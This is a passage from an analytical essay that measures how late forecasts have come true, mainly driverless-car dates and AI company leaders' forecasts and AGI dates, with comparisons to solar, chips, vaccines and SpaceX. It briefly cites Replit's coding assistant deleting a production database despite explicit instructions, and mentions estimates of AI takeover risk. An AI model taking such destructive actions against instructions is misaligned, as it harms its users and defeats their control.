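| Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most rides autonomous by 2021 | Yes | No | No | Not yet |
| Musk, April 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Yes | No | No | Not yet |

A near date for familiar work best distinguishes the accurate forecasts from the rest. Two of the three forecasts with such a date came true on time, compared with none of the other five, although Honda's came close. Committing large sums didn't go with greater accuracy. Of the five companies that had done so, one was on time, one was slightly late and three missed badly. Three of the six forecasts with a clear test came true on time or nearly so. Neither of the two vaguer forecasts did, but two cases are very few. The full set is also small, at eight forecasts,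 and isn't a random sample.

Some near dates are also met only because the company forecast something easy. A car delivering itself once, over 15 miles, is a much smaller achievement than a million robotaxis. A near date also carries little information unless it is based on familiar work, as Musk's annual forecasts of full autonomy show.

Musk's series of forecasts is also the best evidence that it helps to check a speaker's record and watch for a date that keeps moving. By the end of 2020 he had missed several deadlines in a row, and listeners would have been right to ignore his next few forecasts. There are too few repeated forecasts from other executives to tell whether these checks work for them too. Comparing public statements with private ones worked in the one case where outsiders could do it, Tesla's letters to California. Statements against the speaker's interest have a mixed record,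 since Pratt was right but Urmson was right only about the slow part of his forecast.

Hardly any driverless-car forecasters faced a penalty for being wrong, so their record is little evidence on whether penalties make forecasts more accurate, though the idea sounds sensible. Paul Christiano did face one, because he bet on driverless cars in ten cities by July 2023. He lost those bets, but his slip ratio of 1.4 is better than Google's 1.6 or Tesla's 3.4, though worse than Honda's. He is only one person, so this is weak evidence. Investors value verifiable supporting facts, and such facts exposed Waymo's shortfall early, but nobody has shown that driverless forecasts with more of them were more accurate.

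An AI company's forecast of its next model's release can be informative because the company has released models before and chooses the date. Its AGI forecast lacks that basis, since reaching AGI depends partly on research with an unknown result. An executive who has correctly predicted a dozen releases has therefore given very little evidence of being able to predict AGI.

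## Scoring AI company leaders' forecasts since 2023

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but the company leaders who gave them also made shorter-term forecasts about AI, and the dates for several of those have passed. Most were too early, though by less than the driverless-car companies' forecasts. People with less at stake mostly did worse than the leaders this time, because they expected too little progress.

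### The forecasts that have come due

In the best-known forecast, made in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that in three to six months the world would be at a point where "AI is writing 90% of the code" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months, though programmers would still decide what the software should do.

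The six months ended in September 2025. The Information then asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, how the forecast had held up. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code. That estimate isn't a measurement, but a study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026) in January, found that AI had written only about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Studies take months to publish, so the true share was probably higher by then, but 29% would have had to triple to reach 90%.

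The forecast did much better inside Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* points out that this narrowed the claim, since in March he had been talking about programming in general. Elsewhere that month he was less exact, saying AI touched "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share between 70% and 90%.

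By Amodei's own account, Anthropic reached 90% in about seven months instead of six, a slip ratio of 1.2. If it only reached 90% in January, the ratio is 1.7. For all software, the ratio was already above 1.7 in January, and it is now about 3.5 if the share is still below 90%. Amodei seems to have forecast his own company's near future fairly well but wrongly assumed that other companies would move as fast.

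In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He also wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. It's hard to say when an agent has joined a workforce, but one test is how much OpenAI's own staff use agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median user among its researchers made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time didn't overtake the researchers' working hours until June or later, about 17 months after the forecast. The forecast allowed 12 months, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is 1.4. OpenAI presumably adopted its own agents sooner than most companies did.

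Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessica Taylor marks this "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of forecasts, but concedes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. During 2025 Musk said superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." The new deadline is the end of this month, and he looks likely to miss it too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's agents were still failing 75% of complex coding tasks in one category of the company's research work.

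Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did better. In July 2025 he said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If September counts as the arrival, it came 14 months after Schmidt's forecast instead of within 12.

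### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI met its most closely watched target on time, by its own measurements. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described the two goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, and Altman repeated the claim at its developer conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

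OpenAI defines the intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. It also said the evidence was mostly about spending, which is a fair criticism of the most quotable figures, including the median researcher's use of more than $600 of computing a day.

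By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) summarized this as agents doing three days' work for every one the researchers do. But the figure counts running time, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still adds to it.

The success rates are more informative. They rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Udinmwen, in November the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at checking on training runs 79% of the time.

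It seems reasonable to count the target as met, with a slip ratio of about 0.9, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and a human intern needs help too. But meeting it is weaker evidence of Altman's foresight than passing an outside test would have been, because "intern-level" was loose enough in October 2025 to leave OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI did acknowledge limits in its post, writing that people still set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents do.

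The table gives the five forecasts whose dates have passed.

| Made | Speaker | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not met | Over 1.4 |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | First agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mid-2026, judging by OpenAI's researchers | About 1.4 |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | Sep 2025 | Oct 2025 at Anthropic, by his account; much later elsewhere | 1.2, or over 1.7 |
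| Jul 2025 | Schmidt | World-class AI mathematicians | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | About 1.2 |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | Intern-level research assistant | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026, by OpenAI's definition | About 0.9 |

The median ratio is 1.2 with the more lenient reading of Amodei's forecast and about 1.4 with the stricter one, compared with at least 2 for the driverless-car companies. Five forecasts from four people are too few to support much more than this comparison, particularly as three of the scores rely on reports from the speakers or their own companies.

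OpenAI has also been too cautious at least once. During 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Millennium problem was solved at least 15 months before 2028, so the forecast's slip ratio is below 0.6 whichever month of 2025 it dates from. OpenAI was describing what it felt sure of, so an early arrival doesn't contradict the forecast, but a company that always exaggerated would be unlikely to have worded it so cautiously.

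Other leaders' forecasts can't be settled yet. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI would probably do "maybe half" of the development on one project within a year. He also predicted that year that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents within 12 to 18 months. Both deadlines have passed or are about to, but scoring the forecasts would require Meta's own figures for those projects. Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that AI would pass every human test by 2029, and Demis Hassabis's main forecasts are about AGI itself.

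In January 2026 Amodei said AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end", which is much broader than his earlier forecast about writing code. The new forecast runs out in late January 2027, and OpenAI's figures for November suggest that its own agents, at least, won't be able to do all that work by then.

### People with less at stake

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders were almost the only people who had expected too much, and only by a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said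 would happen in six months took between six and 18 months, a slip ratio of between 1 and 3.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, because a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress helps vindicate him. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. But most of his evidence is test scores and revenue figures that anyone can look up, and he includes his own failures, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

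The table also includes results from a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the survey with two other organisations.

| Forecasters | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
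| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solving a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Epoch's 421 | FrontierMath | 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Epoch's 421 | SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Epoch's 421 | Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% at end of 2025 | 82% |
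| Epoch's 421 | OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Epoch's 421 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |

The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. Todd had predicted that this length would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October his prediction seemed on track.

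The most striking miss is the 2054 date, the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They expected the problem to take about 29 years, but it took less than two, a slip ratio of about 0.06. Even Todd, who follows AI closely, thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

Epoch's respondents were much more accurate about test scores, but they were an unusual group, recruited mainly through the newsletter and X posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more bullish than almost anyone outside the companies, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them a four-month-old starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch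 calculated that even with an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion and the fastest growth many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

Within the group, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the results about as well as those who expected it sooner, so being right about next year's test scores doesn't show that someone's AGI date is right.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread the early part of the curve. A score that doubles each period goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, but someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points each period will expect 10% at the end.

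Those explanations suggest that the outsiders' errors aren't independent. Nearly all of them came from underestimating the same burst of progress, so a hundred forecasts that were too slow don't amount to a hundred separate cases, just as Musk's thirty forecasts about Tesla didn't amount to thirty. If progress had slowed in 2025, the outsiders' forecasts would have looked much better than the company leaders'.

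Two earlier surveys show how quickly the balance of forecasting errors can change. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged in 2023 that six had come earlier than the experts' median date and six later. When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the new panel expected much slower progress than actually followed. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine within three months of the survey, although the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

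Alexander suspects that the experts picked a number of years that sounded right for how hard each task seemed. Someone who always says "six years" about a moderately hard problem will look accurate if it takes seven, but far off if asked again just before it is solved. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, so these dates got about six months closer each year, compared with three months for Musk's date for driverless Teslas. Yet several of the milestones were about to be reached, so a date that keeps receding is poor evidence that the event is far away.

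Some respondents didn't know what AI could already do. The 2022 panel expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander reckons it had already done so in 2021. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, whose forecast for that milestone was also 2025. Forecasters with no product to sell can still be wrong if they haven't kept up with what AI can do.

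Todd and most other forecasters without a stake correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now. Epoch's respondents overestimated the public's interest. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

One group also erred in the same direction as the company leaders. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was among the most aggressive forecasts from outside the companies. Todd reports that events have since moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, which corresponds to slip ratios of 1.1 to 1.4. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

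### Counting hits or measuring delay

Counting only hits makes AI forecasts look like mostly hype. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and only one had come true. All three forecasts by company leaders missed. These were Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents, and Musk's on AI smarter than any human. The other miss was a 2016 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The hit was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on against Paul Christiano.

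Taylor's collection gives a similar impression. Taylor evaluates 12 of its forecasts about 2025 and marks one correct and one partly correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks. This was a fairly safe kind of prediction, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. Taylor also warns that people who make bold forecasts about next year tend to expect a lot from AI.

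Todd looked at some of the same events and concluded that the leaders were only slightly early. Both findings can be true. For example, if a chief executive predicts that ten events will each happen within six months, and they take 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18 months, only one happens on time. The executive scores 10%, but the average delay is less than six months.

Suppose a sceptic thinks each event will take ten years. The sceptic says no every time when asked whether it will happen within six months, and scores 90%. But the sceptic's dates are wrong by about nine years on average, so somebody planning for these events would have done far better to listen to the executive.

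Giving probabilities doesn't remove the problem. One forecaster in Taylor's collection, Aidan McLau, put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so he gets 0.36 on the squared-error score used above for Christiano's bets. A researcher who expected a solution in 2054 might have put the chance for 2025 at 1%, and would get a nearly perfect 0.0001. But AI solved one nine months after McLau's deadline and 28 years before the researcher's date. The scores don't reflect this because the yes-or-no question had only one deadline, which happened to fall just before the event.

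Whether a forecast counts as a hit or a miss also depends on how the scorer defines the test. Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists. The Ledger marked his forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows Hinton was wrong to say that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well the software reads scans.

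A ledger of settled forecasts will also tend to contain more short-term forecasts, since they come due first. By September, AI Forecast Ledger listed three of its six open forecasts as on track, up from one in August. The additions were Huang's forecast about human tests and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029. Neither counts toward the score of one in five until it is settled.

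Scoring forecasts by their delay can be too forgiving. A company that needed AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 to justify hiring fewer programmers would have been badly served by Amodei's forecast, however small the forecast's slip ratio. But the delay is what matters to a reader who only wants to know roughly when something will happen.

### The AGI dates still open

The table lists the main dates leaders have given for AGI or something close to it. Only Hassabis and OpenAI have given or repeated theirs since the summer of 2026. The other dates are at least a year old unless noted, and a leader who hasn't repeated a date may have changed it privately.

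| Speaker | Event | Date given | Has it moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | A year later than his 2024 forecast |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not between March and September 2025 |
| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 or 2028 | No later version |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Unchanged since October 2025 |
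| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI, with a 50% chance | 2028 | No later version |
| Altman | AGI, "probably" | By January 2029, the end of the US president's term | His February 2026 remarks about 2028 are consistent with it |
| Hassabis | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Earlier |
| Huang | AI passes every human test | 2029 | No later version |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | AI that learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 | No later version |

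Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. The Ledger records him giving AGI five to ten years on one occasion in 2025. On another occasion that year, he said three to five years for a system that could come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew. The first forecast ran from 2030 to 2035, and the second ends by the time the first begins. Driverless-car executives almost never moved their dates earlier. Hassabis could be responding to the same results that proved the superforecasters wrong, although an earlier date also suits his companies.

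Musk's AGI date slipped by a year in about a year, as his dates for driverless Teslas did. When he moved the date, he also made the test harder, from AI smarter than any single person to AI smarter than anyone at anything.

Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is the one to watch, because it comes due within months and the company wrote down what it meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official AGI date, and explains why its author doubts the prediction. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. The system would also be able to use any interface available to a person doing digital work, reason by itself through tasks lasting hours,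 days or weeks, and interact with the physical world.

These abilities are arriving at different times. AI has probably reached the Nobel standard in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, far short of handling tasks that take weeks. If that's still roughly true in spring 2027, Anthropic will have missed its date while being right about one of the hardest parts. The forecast would count as a miss in a ledger, and its slip ratio would start at 1 and rise.

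All five settled forecasts in the first table had horizons of two years or less, and four had horizons of a year or less. Most of the AGI forecasts have longer horizons, so even a small slip ratio would mean a longer delay. At a ratio of 1.4, a date three years away would slip by more than a year.

The nearest thing to a settled long-range forecast is a remark Amodei made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023. He thought a model might seem like a generally well-educated human, even after an hour's conversation, within two or three years. That meant 2025 or 2026, and most people who have used a recent model would probably agree that it came true. But Amodei said the answer depended on the threshold, and the leaders all now mean much more by AGI than a machine that can hold an educated conversation for an hour.

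## Judging whether the driverless record applies to AGI

Most milestones forecast by driverless-car companies have taken about twice as long as promised or longer, and several still haven't been reached. Milestones forecast by AI leaders since 2023 have typically taken 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as promised, but they were smaller achievements than AGI and were mostly forecast a year or less ahead. Which record is the better guide to an AGI date depends on how much AGI resembles driving.

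The argument for using the driverless record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies with money at stake gave dates for driverless cars that were far too early.
2. AI companies have a similar stake in the dates they give for AGI.
3. The difficulties that delayed driverless cars will delay AGI by about as much.
4. So listeners should move AGI dates later by about as much as the driverless dates slipped.

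The record supports the first premise, although six companies working on the same technology may count as fewer than two independent cases. The second also seems right, but sharing a motive doesn't make companies equally late. Pfizer had billions of dollars at stake when it gave a date for its covid vaccine and was only about a month late. The delay also depends on how hard the work is, so most of the dispute is about the third premise.

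### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the most direct argument for that premise in 2019, when he argued that driving is an easier problem than AGI and so has to be solved first. Counting Urmson's 30 to 50 years from 2019 means driving would be solved between 2049 and 2069, and AGI would come later still. On this basis, Brooks called even an average expert forecast of 2099 for AGI wildly optimistic.

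The argument depends on the date when machines will be able to drive anywhere, but Urmson's figure seems to include the time needed to build millions of driverless cars and replace the old ones. The first car that can drive anywhere could arrive decades before most cars on the road can do so.

Even with a better date, the argument only establishes which comes first. Someone sure that driving is 30 years away should conclude that AGI is at least as far off, but good evidence that AGI is three years away would be a reason to think driving is close too, since AGI could presumably help write the software. In 2019 there was much more evidence about cars than about AGI, so it made sense to reason from cars to AGI. There is less reason to do so now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

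That result also casts doubt on the idea that driving is easier than intellectual work. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that driving could be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science, because evolution has made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy and do well at things people find hard. Brooks's argument therefore holds only if AGI is defined to include physical skills such as driving.

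### From a demonstration to a product

Brooks argues more convincingly that there is a gap between a machine that usually works and one that people can rely on. In 1987 he heard the engineer Ernst Dickmanns describe a vehicle that had driven itself on a motorway outside Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. Waymo opened its service to the public 33 years later. When a Tesla owner offered him a ride to show how far the technology had come, Brooks replied that average performance is a poor guide to unusual cases, which were holding up deployment.

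The gap can be so wide because even a low error rate adds up over a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it will finish 99% of the time. The first agent could give an impressive demonstration, but it would have to make a hundred times fewer mistakes before anyone could leave it to do the job without supervision.

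Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) looked for this gap in AI agents. They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and measured whether the agents gave consistent results when repeating a task, coped with rewording and faults, predicted their own failures, and avoided causing serious damage. Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only modestly. The newest models came out after the study, so the gap may have narrowed.

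How much this matters depends on whether one success is enough. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, if the tries are independent, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can throw away the failed attempts, whereas a passenger needs every journey to go well. This may partly explain why AI solved famous maths problems before it could reliably finish an afternoon's work at OpenAI.

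### Where driving is unusual

Christiano agreed in 2023 that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was larger than test scores suggest, and he expected to see it throughout machine learning. But he thought driving was an extreme case. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and what matters most is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Drivers must make quick decisions they can't check first, whereas programmers can test their code before anyone uses it.

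There is good reason to expect shorter delays for work that someone can check, but only if the check happens before a mistake does damage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, which in July 2025 deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. As companies leave agents to work alone more, the agents' work becomes more like driving, where a mistake can do harm before anyone can correct it.

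Cars also limit how much computing the software can use. The computer has to fit in the car, run off its battery and react almost at once. A reader who replied to Christiano estimated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or less than 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. By the same estimate, ten times as much computing would cut the car's range by about 6%, and a hundred times as much would cut it drastically. AI companies can run much bigger models in data centres and let them work on a problem for hours. Brooks points out that the largest models need more than a terabyte of memory, which is too expensive for a phone or a robot. That will hold back robots, but not necessarily an AGI that runs in a data centre.

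So far, regulation has delayed driverless cars more than it has delayed AI. GM needed federal permission for a car without a steering wheel, but AI companies can usually release a model without asking anyone, though that could change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to 12. Such a pause would delay AGI for a reason unrelated to how hard it is to build.

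### What the people doing the work expected

Another difference Christiano saw is that insiders were less optimistic than he was about driverless cars but more optimistic about AGI. The people in the driverless-car industry whom he consulted in 2016 thought his forecast was far too optimistic. In 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, at about 30% by July 2033. The AGI researchers he most respected thought that was too low.

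This difference is real, but Christiano chose whose opinions to count. He acknowledged that the wider machine-learning field seemed about as sceptical of AGI as it had been of driverless cars. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed later that year gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Selection probably explains part of the agreement among people who work on AGI, as it does with company founders.

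Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner. In a November 2026 interview, published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies didn't slow down. His 2023 forecast of a 30% chance over ten years works out to about 3.5% a year if spread evenly. His new estimate for the coming year is roughly ten times that, even though superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his forecast partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

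*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. It's hard to see the forecast as an attempt to raise OpenAI's value, because he used it to argue that the company should stop some of its most important research. But he also runs an AI safety research organisation, which will seem more important to donors if superintelligence is close. And his own forecast for driverless cars was too early, even though he had nothing to sell.

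He also thought people were concluding too much from a single technology. His lost bets made him somewhat more sceptical of early dates. But he had made many other predictions about AI over those seven years, and he thought he had underestimated the speed of progress about as often as he had overestimated it.

### A capability and its spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for slow change. They separate inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and spreading those products through the economy, and each can delay the next. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours because it could play huge numbers of games against itself without hurting anyone. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two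 decades because each stage had to be safe before the companies could expand to the next.

Companies also need time to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

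Narayanan and Kapoor, who are often cited as sceptics about AGI dates, say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) goes further and calls technical progress more predictable than its social effects. Its example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose 2021 forecasts about the technology were "eerily accurate" while his forecasts about its effects on society mostly weren't. So their work is a reason to expect a long delay between AGI and its economic effects, but not much of a reason to move the date of AGI itself.

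That changes if AI can't reach AGI without feedback from the outside world. *Lab vs. Life* identifies the need for this feedback as a main difference between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, in which a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory. AI can learn mathematics in a laboratory because a computer can check its proofs. But a lot of what people know about their jobs isn't written down, and a model may have to learn it in each industry separately. An AGI that could do nearly all intellectual work would need that knowledge.

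In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that new research ideas typically take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. The operating system Linux, for example, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

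Brooks is right about the habit, but some technologies have spread faster. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years, not decades. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, which supports this argument so far. But a company can pay for AI long before AI changes how its staff work, so revenue is weak evidence about the wider economy.

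Most AI leaders give a date when AGI will exist, whereas Ford, GM and Lyft promised large-scale services. The closest driverless equivalent to an AGI date is therefore the first public ride, for which Google's slip ratio was 1.6 and Ghosn's was about 1 on a generous reading. Even that is a stricter test, because a car has to be safe enough for the public before it can carry a passenger, whereas a company could announce AGI while it is still in the laboratory.

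### Technologies that kept to their dates

Some technologies have arrived on time or early, even when the forecasters had a stake in them. The table compares five forecasts about other technologies. They were chosen for contrast, so they can't show how often such forecasts come true.

| Forecast | Time given | Time taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, 2011: power from large solar plants at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour by 2020 | 9.9 years | 6.6 years | 0.7 |
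| US chip industry roadmap, 1994: 130-nanometre chips in 2004 | About 10 years | About 7 years | 0.7 |
| Pfizer, May 2020: covid vaccine around the end of October | 5 months | 6 months | 1.2 |
| Intel, July 2015: 10-nanometre chips by the end of 2017 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years, in volume | 1.7 |
| Musk, SpaceX, September 2017: two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 | 5.3 years | Over 9.2 years | Over 1.7 |

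Solar power is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too little. In 2022, the Oxford researcher Rupert Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that's a fall of about 80% instead of 23%. Much like the people who underestimated AI in 2025, the modellers wrongly assumed that a fast trend was about to slow down.

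The chip industry shows that a good forecasting record can end, leaving anyone who relies on it too trusting. In 1994 American chip companies agreed on a roadmap that gave a date for each new generation. It scheduled features of 130 nanometres for 2004, and the companies reached that size in about 2001. The roadmap probably helped them meet its dates, because suppliers could use it to plan their equipment. But Intel later struggled for years with its 10-nanometre generation. In July 2015 it delayed the first of these chips to the second half of 2017, and laptops using them didn't go on sale in large numbers until autumn 2019.

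The covid vaccine was a new product, but it arrived close to its forecast date. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in May 2020 that there could be a vaccine around the end of October if everything went well, and Britain authorised it on 2 December. Scientists had already spent years on related vaccines, governments paid for doses in advance, and regulators reviewed the data as it came in. Distributing it took longer than forecast. US officials had planned for 20 million Americans to get a first dose by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million, about a seventh of that number, had done so by 30 December.

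SpaceX has been both faster and slower than outsiders expected. Musk's plan to land cargo on Mars in 2022 was openly aspirational, and Brooks noted in January 2026 that Starship, the rocket meant for the job, still hadn't reached orbit. But the company's older rocket, the Falcon 9, had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year that Brooks admitted he hadn't expected. SpaceX already had a working Falcon 9 and needed to fly it more often, whereas it still had to get Starship to work.

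The base rate depends heavily on how these cases are grouped. The solar forecast and the two chip forecasts were about improving something that companies already made in large numbers, and their median slip ratio is 0.7. The vaccine, the Mars landing and the six driverless forecasts were about doing something for the first time, and their median is at least 1.9, even if every unresolved forecast came true today. A date three years away becomes about two years away with the first ratio and nearly six with the second. The median for all 11 forecasts is between 1.7 and 3.4, depending on what happens to the unresolved ones.

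AGI forecasts have something in common with each group. AI models have been improving along fairly steady trends, as solar panels did, so a forecast of next year's test scores belongs with the solar forecast. But an AGI date is at least partly a forecast of something new, because nobody knows what test score amounts to AGI or whether the current methods will get there. The Department of Energy, by contrast, named a price that anyone could check, for a product that already existed.

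### Software, adoption and physical work

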